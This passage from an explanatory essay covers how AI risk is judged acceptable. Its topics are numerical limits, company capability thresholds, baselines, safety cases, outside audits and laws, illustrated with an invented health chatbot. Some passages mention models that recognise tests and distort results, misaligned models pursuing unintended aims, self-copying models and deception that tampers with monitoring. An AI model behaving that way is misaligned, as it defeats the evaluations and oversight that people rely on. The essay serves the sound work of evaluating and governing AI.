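In American aviation, the guideline for a failure that could destroy an airliner is a probability of about one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators derived it from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of them, or one in ten million flight-hours, came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided that rate equally among them.

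The limit therefore applies to each failure, and it protects passengers only if engineers can list the failures. If the chatbot's team divided its limit of 1 injury a year equally among ten known hazards, each would be allowed to cause at most 0.1 injuries a year. If nobody had listed the nurse line, injuries from it alone would have been nine times the whole limit.

Britain's nuclear regulator treats a 1 in 10,000 risk of death from accidents each year as the most a new plant should impose on people living nearby. Below 1 in a million a year, inspectors normally stop asking for improvements. Between those levels, they concentrate on whether the operator has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. British law requires an operator to adopt a safeguard unless the sacrifice it requires is *grossly disproportionate* to the risk it removes.

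The word "grossly" makes the British test stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a nurse on duty around the clock could read doubtful conversations and catch half of the 60 missed emergencies. This would prevent 0.9 serious injuries a year at a cost of £360,000, or £400,000 per injury. If the operator values preventing an injury at £250,000, an ordinary comparison would reject hiring the nurse. The British test would probably require it, because a cost 1.6 times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. But the law sets no ratio, and two honest assessors could disagree about a cost five times the benefit.

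Another approach is to require that a new system be no worse than the one it replaces, as French railways have long done. This avoids the need to agree on how much harm is tolerable, because people already live with the old system. The drawback is that if the old system is poor, the standard for the new one is low.

| Kind of limit | Rule for the invented chatbot | Result at 1.8 injuries a year |
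|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit on harm | No more than 1 serious injury a year | Fails |
| As far as reasonably practicable | Add every safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate | Fails until the operator hires the nurse |
| No worse than the existing system | No more than 2.5, the telephone line's figure | Passes |
| Capability threshold | The model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon | Passes, whatever the number of injuries |

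If the operator closes the chatbot for exceeding the numerical limit and everyone phones the advice line instead, 0.7 more people a year will be seriously harmed. If the operator only requires the chatbot to beat the telephone line, it has no reason to hire the nurse. The team could have combined the two rules in advance, for instance by letting the chatbot open if it beat the telephone line and stay open after a year only if the number of people seriously harmed had fallen to 1 a year.

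### What the companies' thresholds trigger

Developers of the most advanced models mainly use capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra under its framework of April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the two levels in that framework. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

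| Company | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Filters, access controls, bug bounties and security controls |
| Anthropic | The model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons | Protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use, and policy advice to governments |
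| Anthropic | AI systems have enough access and ability to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | A public account of the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk |
| Anthropic | AI can replace the company's researchers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Security research, records of all critical development work, alignment assessments, stronger internal red teaming and outside review |
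| OpenAI | High: the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | Critical: the model could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research | Review of a safety case before outside release and, for advanced research abilities, before large-scale internal use |

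Some of these thresholds are much more specific than others. Anthropic does not put a number on "significantly help", but it defines a doubled pace as two years' progress in one. If a measure of AI development normally grows 9-fold each year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at a doubled pace. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended pace it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

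Even this definition has been hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out an earlier form of the threshold required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It rewrote the policy two weeks later and revised the definition again in April and July. In its August risk report, it estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus for investors that the threshold had been met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, but outsiders cannot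 check Anthropic's forecast because they have not seen it.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The first version of its policy, from 2023, promised a pause in development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone. It has already finished some of the planned work. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it met its goal for internal red teaming of the filters against chemical and biological weapons.

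*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, notes that the company had set Critical thresholds but had not yet specified how it would respond if a model reached them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached one of them.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to that finding and to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It required the strictest security for work on Astra, and monitoring whenever Astra used tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers. These measures were substantial, and some delayed the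 company's research, but OpenAI was deciding on many of them when it already had the model and so had the most to lose from strict requirements.

### Whether capability can stand in for risk

A capability threshold limits what a model can do, but harm also depends on who uses the model, how they use it, and what safeguards are in place. An early threshold in Anthropic's policy concerned models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. A model reached it by passing at least half of a set of tasks, and it passed a task by succeeding at least 10% of the time. *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 paper from the think tank IAPS, argues that such a threshold is hard to translate into a level of risk to society. In October 2024, Anthropic demoted the threshold to a checkpoint for further tests because it no longer believed that those abilities called for stronger safeguards.

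A more recent case also shows the difference between capability and risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold for automated research. Conversely, the invented chatbot injures people even though it is far below any company's threshold.

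The alternative is to set a limit on the harm itself. IAPS gives the example of a 0.01% chance of a biological catastrophe that would not have been possible without AI. To apply that limit, someone would have to distinguish a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in 1,000 chance. Current estimates are not that precise, as the tenfold disagreements in SaferAI's study of cybercrime showed. Developers can, however, measure many capabilities before they have to decide whether to release a system.

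Limits on harm can also leave out how likely the harm is. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports on a confidential draft law that set the bar at over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A limit like this needs to state a likelihood, because many useful tools could conceivably contribute to 51 deaths. It also does little about everyday harm, since the chatbot would take almost 28 years to injure 50 people.

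For some dangers, governments have imposed outright bans without estimating the risk. Jackson and colleagues cite the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. Banning a weapon is easier than banning a general ability such as finding security flaws, which defenders also need.

The reply makes a persuasive case for using capability thresholds as alarms. A model that may have crossed one deserves a full assessment even if nobody can yet quantify the harm. But the reply does not show that a model below every threshold is acceptable, or that a model above one is unacceptable once it has good safeguards. OpenAI partly accounts for this by also evaluating how likely severe harm is in actual use with the safeguards in place. Developers still tend to give their verdict in words, as when Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low, and readers cannot compare "low" with a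 limit unless someone gives it a number.

### Choosing a baseline

The telephone line is the right comparison for the chatbot only if the chatbot's users would otherwise have phoned it. Suppose 12,000 of the 20,000 people with emergencies would have done so. At the line's usual rate, 1.5 of them would have been seriously harmed. The other 8,000 would have called an ambulance or gone straight to a doctor, and 0.1 of them would have been seriously harmed. The baseline is then 1.6, so the chatbot, at 1.8, makes things slightly worse. An operator who wanted to launch could easily overlook those 8,000 people.

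Moving baselines cause a different problem. Suppose the operator approves any update that is no more than 10% riskier than the previous version, an increase that would be hard for its tests to detect anyway. After four updates that each add 10%, the chatbot causes 2.6 serious injuries a year, more than the telephone line. After ten, it causes 4.7. The risk has more than doubled, even though every update passed and nobody proposed an increase that large.

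Total risk can also grow when companies judge their own risk by comparing it with their rivals'. If five similar chatbots each injure 1.8 people a year and a sixth attracts 20,000 new users with emergencies, the sixth is no worse than the others, but total injuries rise from 9 to 10.8 a year. Even a fixed limit for each operator fails if a service is split up. Ten operators with a tenth of the users each would all report 0.18 injuries a year, below a limit of 1, but together they would still injure 1.8 people. A limit should therefore include a rate per emergency, and a regulator has to add up the totals.

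Comparing a model's risk with that of models already available can become circular when the risk is deliberate misuse. If a criminal can choose among five equally helpful models, each developer can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own would change little, even though the criminal would have no such model if all five developers withdrew theirs. This argument from marginal risk is sound for each developer, but it leaves none of them responsible for the danger they create together.

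Anthropic argues for considering its rivals because a careful developer that paused alone could leave those with the weakest protections to set the pace. This is a serious argument, but also a convenient one for any company that wants to continue. Anthropic has set conditions for using it. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal comparison, it must explain in its risk report what it knows about competitors, what benefits justify going ahead and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the report.

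Anthropic also promises to delay work on its most capable models, as needed, if it has a clear lead or if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk. Neither promise covers a close race in which some rivals have weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to continue would be greatest. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

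A fixed baseline prevents the drift. In its threshold for new weapons, Anthropic compares what a team could do with the model to what it could do otherwise, for example in a world where the best AI models are those from 2023. A new model then can't look harmless merely by comparison with later models, including Anthropic's own. The chatbot's operator could likewise compare every update with the version it first approved.

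### Safety cases

Whichever limit applies, somebody has to show that the system meets it. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases were formally introduced in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

The chatbot's team would struggle to write one for a full launch, though it could defend a smaller claim. With the nurse on duty, the best guess falls to 0.9 serious injuries a year, but the top of the range is about 2.4, over the limit of 1.

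| Part | Invented chatbot |
|---|---|
| Claim | A one-year trial with a tenth of the expected users will stay within the limit of 1 serious injury |
| Argument | The chatbot, checker and nurse will together miss about 3 of 2,000 emergencies, and few missed emergencies end in serious injury |
| Evidence | Tests on emergency conversations, including ones the chatbot had already missed; an estimate of 0.09 injuries, with 0.24 at the top of the range |
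| Doubts | Nobody has measured how many users rely on a wrong answer; the hazard list may be incomplete; the nurse may miss more at four in the morning |

The trial is no safer for each user than a full launch, so the case should also compare the chatbot with what those users would otherwise do. The best guess for the chatbot is 0.9, which is better than the baseline of 1.6, but the team could not be 95% confident that the chatbot is better. An honest author would list this uncertainty among the doubts, and the operator could use the trial to resolve it.

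Anthropic's August risk report contains a real argument of this kind about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The argument consists of eight numbered claims and a list of limitations. One claim is that severe, unknown misalignment across most situations is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, but each is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Weak arguments can add up to a strong one only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. If a model can recognise every kind of test and distort the results, several of these arguments could fail together, much as the chatbot and its checker miss the same unusual messages.

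### A critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues work in safety assurance, the field that developed safety cases. They argue that AI researchers use the term but have adopted little of the method. In established practice, engineers start the case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. Work on an AI safety case mostly begins once the model exists, and the argument that the model is safe to release rests on testers not having found dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the argument.

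Critics also find faults in the arguments in safety cases. In one published framework, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests on evidence, with no argument to explain why that evidence is sufficient. Some researchers propose turning safety arguments into fixed standards, but the strength of a safety case is that it fits a particular system and changes with it. Others propose writing a separate case for each stage of training, but this could hide problems that arise between stages.

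On this view, AI researchers therefore lose their main reason for using safety cases. They justify safety cases by citing their record in industries such as nuclear power, but that record comes from methods the researchers have mostly left out. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision the company has already made. They note a similar complaint from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who argues that safety cases have bad effects on people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

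The point about borrowed credibility is convincing. The comparison with aircraft is weaker, because an engineer who thickens a wing spar knows fairly well what will happen, whereas a developer who changes the training data often has to test the model to find out. AI developers will therefore have to rely more on testing the finished system than aerospace engineers do. But developers still make many decisions that a case could cover from the start, such as which data to exclude and what the model may connect to. Anthropic's risk report partly does this, since one of its supporting claims concerns the training processes. The critique's own case study, on deceptive models and weapons, illustrates the method but does not test whether it finds more problems.

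One remedy that AI researchers have suggested is a *risk case*, an argument that the system is dangerous, for reviewers to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. This is a reason for caution, but it does not show that using the two together would fail for AI. A clinician with no stake in the chatbot's launch could spend a week writing the strongest case that it is dangerous. Outside reviewers, discussed in the next section, can do this more credibly than colleagues.

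### How mature acceptance decisions are

Aviation and nuclear power have generally accepted numerical limits on risk, decades of practice, and regulators who can refuse permission. Their limits don't transfer directly to general-purpose AI, because applying them requires estimates of harm that nobody can yet make reliably. An operator with a narrow product and good records, such as the chatbot's operator, could adopt similar limits now. The requirement to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable also has a long legal history, but assessors can disagree about which further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the risk they remove.

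Comparison with an existing system is easy to repeat once everyone agrees on the baseline. But few people will have measured how well the old system works, and estimating the telephone line's 2.5 injuries would take as careful a study as estimating the chatbot's 1.8.

Companies have written definitions of capability thresholds, but these differ between companies and change often. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between February and July 2026. Informed assessors can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold for automated research. METR still considered it plausible that they had.

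Other industries have established notations and a large literature for safety cases, but there is no accepted standard for what a safety case for advanced AI must contain or how strong it must be. A developer could start building a record by stating in each safety case what it expects to happen after release, such as "fewer than 5 missed emergencies in the first year", and publishing the actual count after that year.

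## Having outsiders check the assessment

The operator of the hypothetical health chatbot chose its own limit, ran its own tests and wrote its own safety case, and it earns nothing until the product launches. A hospital deciding whether to recommend the chatbot therefore has good reason to want an outsider to check the assessment. How much the outsider finds depends largely on the access the operator gives them.

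### What an outsider can check

An outside assessor can check whether the team followed its procedure, whether its tests give the same results when repeated, and whether the evidence supports its conclusions.

| Check | Question about the invented chatbot | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Did the team set its limit before it saw the results, and did two nurses score every reply? | Dated records, the hazard register, interviews with staff |
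| Tests | Does a fresh sample of emergency messages give the same failure rate? | The version the public will use, with and without its filter, and the scoring rules |
| Conclusions | Does the evidence show that the chatbot will cause no more than 1 serious injury a year? | All of the above, unfavourable results, live conversations, and freedom to question people outside the company |

A team can pass the first check and fail the third. For example, when the nurse line still closed at midnight, an auditor could have found every record in order because nobody had entered the line in the register.

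*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of access. With *black-box* access, an assessor sends messages and reads the replies, which is enough to measure how often the chatbot plays down chest pain. *Gray-box* access adds a partial view of how the model reached its reply, such as its written reasoning. *White-box* access covers the whole model, including its internal activity. Assessors may also need "outside-the-box" material, such as training data, logs, internal documents and versions of the model that don't refuse requests. Without the logs, for example, they could not tell whether a company had run ten tests and reported only the best three. In January 2026, most outside evaluators had only black-box access.

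### Four levels of assurance

Because audits differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. A level describes how confident the auditors can be in their findings, so an audit at one of the higher levels could still find that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What it can still miss | Rough cost | Forecast readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
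| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, selected documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| 2, moderate | Months | Gray-box access, extensive records, interviews across the company | Problems in areas nobody sampled, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, any document or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
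| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, unannounced visits | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At level 2, they rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Both levels can catch mistakes, but auditors need level 3 or 4 to have much chance of catching deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

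The scheme gives buyers and regulators a useful vocabulary, but its cost figures are rough estimates and the forecasts for levels 3 and 4 depended on heavy investment. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that carry out such assessments, and would gain from more demand for them.

The levels are for developers of advanced models, not for firms that build on those models, but the costs indicate what a smaller operator would pay. A level 1 audit would cost roughly as much as employing a nurse for a year to read the chatbot's doubtful conversations. The nurse would prevent 0.9 serious injuries in that year. An audit prevents injuries only if it finds a problem, but one that had found the closed nurse line would have prevented nine serious injuries a year.

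### Short tests, small budgets and differing methods

Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors rarely had more than a few weeks for a test and often had only days, while aviation certification takes months. Suppose two outside nurses can together score 60 of the chatbot's emergency conversations a day. In five days they would score 300, too few to rule out 200 mishandled emergencies a year even if every reply was safe. They would need ten weeks to score the 3,000 conversations, all without an unsafe reply, that the original limit requires.

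Assessors also have far less computing power and fewer staff than the developers they check. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessment of advanced AI. Some assessors lose part of their short testing period to software faults or low query limits, and companies sometimes change a model during a test, which can make the earlier results useless.

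Different assessors assume different attackers, score replies differently and set different pass marks, often without writing these choices down. Two reports on the same model may therefore not be comparable. Most assessors work under confidential contracts, so readers often can't find out what the company allowed the assessors to test or publish.

Outside testing has still found real faults. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which identified problems that developers fixed before release. This is good evidence that outside testing helps, though it doesn't show how much the testers missed.

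One way to give outside assessors more time is to place them inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has begun working with such embedded evaluators. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, a problem that more time would not solve.

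### Why the most important claims are hard to reproduce

Vishwarupe and colleagues argued in May 2026 that the safety claims with the greatest consequences are often the least reproducible. Anyone can rerun a standard test of image recognition, because the images and code are public. Developers usually publish only a summary figure for how often their models refuse harmful requests. When they conclude that a model's risk to society is acceptable, outsiders can seldom trace how they reached that conclusion.

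As evidence, Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which developers averaged 40 out of 100 for transparency. No major developer had adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Vishwarupe and colleagues also discuss Claude Mythos Preview, which they chose because it was the most cooperative disclosure they could find. Anthropic released the model in April 2026 with a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside groups evaluated it. But Anthropic had removed key passages from the risk assessment, and outsiders could not reproduce the main safety claims.

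The pattern is probably real, but nobody has measured it well. The researchers ranked the claims by reproducibility using their own judgement, and a general transparency score does not show whether anyone could repeat a particular safety test. A better study would sample 50 claims about ability and 50 about safety, and try to reproduce them all.

Companies also have good reasons to withhold some material. A detailed account of how a model could help someone make a weapon might help someone make one, and a full description of a filter makes it easier to evade. Published test questions can leak into training data. Brundage and colleagues add that model weights and training methods are trade secrets, and that privacy and export laws limit who may see some records.

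Vishwarupe and colleagues accept most of this. For papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, they propose publication by default and confidential review where publication would be dangerous. Researchers who can't show their evidence even in confidence would have to weaken their claim. For example, they could still describe a weapons test that they keep secret, but they couldn't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold. The same rule would suit company reports, although a conference can't impose it on companies.

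Confidential review answers most of the worry about secrets, since companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors and potential buyers. It also addresses a problem with Anthropic's own long reports. Amodei admitted in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). METR has read the unredacted version of one company safety document and said publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. The public still has to trust METR, but METR has less reason than the company to hide bad news.

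### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require large developers to assess some risks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, describes a way to meet the AI Act's requirements.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations, with the fullest duties for those with yearly revenue over $500 million |
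| Risks to assess | Under the Code, weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and any other systemic risks the developer identifies | Catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage |
| Who sees the results | The EU's AI Office receives a report on each model | The public sees the company's framework and a summary for each new model; the state receives summaries of risks from internal use |
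| Outside assessors | The Code requires them, with exceptions, including when the developer cannot find a qualified one | The company need not use any, but must disclose how far it did |
| Start date | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 |

Neither set of rules settles how to do the assessment. The AI Act requires developers to test models with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. As Jackson and colleagues point out, Measure 3.3 of the Code leaves "state of the art" risk modelling undefined. One developer could submit a coloured risk matrix and another a simulation with thousands of estimates, and both could claim to comply. Open wording lets the rules keep up with better methods, but until experts agree, officials will have to judge methods case by case.

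SB 53 leaves even more to the company. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, and the state can fine it for breaking the promises it makes there. This gives a company a reason to promise little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, observe that new laws increasingly rely on these documents to hold companies to account. A vague framework therefore weakens the legal duty. SB 53 also lets companies remove trade secrets and dangerous details from what they publish if they explain why and keep the full version for five years.

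CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American states and other governments have adopted similar duties, including a safety framework, public disclosure and risk assessment. They agree much more on what companies must produce than on how to judge its quality. None of these duties would apply to the invented chatbot's operator, because it has not trained a model of that size, but medical device rules might.

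### The dispute over new legislation

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed that Congress go further. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes his five principles. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test each model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even training, through a defined legal process. Embedded evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to safety practices. The other two principles would limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the whole industry advances. Amodei's main argument for a law is that voluntary promises fail if a single company ignores them.

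David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that firms making many small custom models cannot. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, particularly when anyone can download and alter them.

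Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more on small companies. A $500,000 audit would cost a company that earns $10 billion a year 0.005% of its revenue, and one that earns $2 million a quarter of its revenue. The smaller company would have to pay only if the law covered it, and Amodei's proposal is for frontier models. But an earlier Anthropic proposal, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, would eventually replace thresholds based on computing power with ones based on capability, because dangerous models are likely to need less computing over time. That makes sense for safety, but it would also bring in smaller firms. Anthropic wants a government agency to review who is covered at least once a year, so a small firm could not be sure of staying exempt.

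Karpf (2026) also questions Anthropic's motives in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that the company was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but the proposed checks could still be useful.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval. Stricter liability rules will apply in Europe from 9 December. Liability spares companies an approval process and gives them a reason to prevent harm that outsiders never thought to test for. But it works only if someone can trace the harm and the company can pay. A family that never learns of a dead relative's conversation with a chatbot will not sue, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth.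 The case for checks before release is strongest for these two kinds of harm, and a law could combine such checks with liability for the rest.

Congress has not acted on either approach. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas got a cool reception outside Anthropic. VandeHei and Allen note that the laboratories signed a voluntary accord in September but no new laws had followed. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but one professor told Stanton that the administration would veto any regulation they passed.

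### How an outside check can fail

When a company pays its assessor, the assessor has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend heavily on a few large clients. Refusing payment does not fully solve this, because an assessor who embarrasses a developer may lose access to its next model.

The company can also get a favourable result from honest assessors if it chooses among them. Suppose five firms would estimate the chatbot's serious injuries at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3 a year. If the company hires the first, it will meet its limit of 1. Anthropic's earlier proposal would counter this "evaluator shopping" by rating evaluators, assigning them to companies and barring financial ties. Insurers or an industry-wide levy could pay for assessments instead, but Brundage and colleagues found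 little evidence on which arrangement works best.

A narrow brief can make an accurate report misleading. An assessor who tests only the chatbot's public website will miss the version in the hospital waiting room, which has no emergency filter. The report may also go out of date within days if the operator changes the filter. Brundage and colleagues describe similar gaps at large developers, which run many versions of a model and may protect their public service well but leave the model's weights easier to steal. They want auditors to examine the whole company and to say which changes would invalidate their findings.

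Some audits check only paperwork. An auditor could confirm that the register lists the nurse line, that a manager signed the entry and that the opening hours appear beside the number. Calling the line at one in the morning would be a better test. Paper checks are useful for finding missing records, but a company can keep thorough records of a poor test.

Finally, an assessor may find a serious problem and have no power to act on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed framework for this weakness. Under this framework, CAISI would evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. The fewer staff CAISI had, the weaker the requirement would be. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* instead calls for the government to have the power to block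 dangerous releases, and for evaluators to have enough funding and access.

### Questions to ask about a published assessment

A reader without special access can still learn a good deal from what a report includes and leaves out.

- Which version did the assessors test, with which tools and safeguards, and is it the one people use?
- How did the team look for hazards, and which did it exclude?
- Did it set its limits before it saw the results?
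- How many trials did it run, how many failed, and what is the highest failure rate that still fits the results?
- Did the testers help the model to perform at its best, and did they check whether it recognised the test?
- Who scored the answers, and how often did the scorers agree?
- Did anyone test the safeguards on cases that had already defeated another safeguard?
- Who chose and paid the outside assessors, and could they publish without the company's approval?
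- How long did they have, and what did the company refuse to show them?
- Has anyone independent read the parts the company withheld?
- What change to the system would make the conclusion out of date?

Readers can't answer any of these questions from the statement "An independent firm found no significant issues". A more informative statement would be "Two nurses, whom the hospital chose and paid, tested the public website for ten weeks and found no dangerous reply in 3,000 emergency conversations in English". It leaves out the hazards nobody tested, but readers can see what it covers and roughly how much risk it rules out.

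### How mature third-party assessment is

Outside assessors can follow established procedures when they check ordinary computer security, such as who can access a company's network. Procedures for auditing AI safety are much newer. Several evaluation organisations formed the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to develop shared standards, but there was still no accepted standard when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. Other people can rarely repeat a private assessment, because its methods, model version and terms of access are often confidential.

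It is also unclear how often two assessors with the same access would agree, or whether outside audits reduce harm. Even in financial auditing, which has had professional standards for decades, auditors have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

A regulator could measure how well AI auditors perform by planting known faults in a test system. It might give two firms a copy of the chatbot with ten faults, including a phone number that nobody answers at night. If one firm found eight and the other found three, buyers would have a much better idea of how far to trust a clean report from each.
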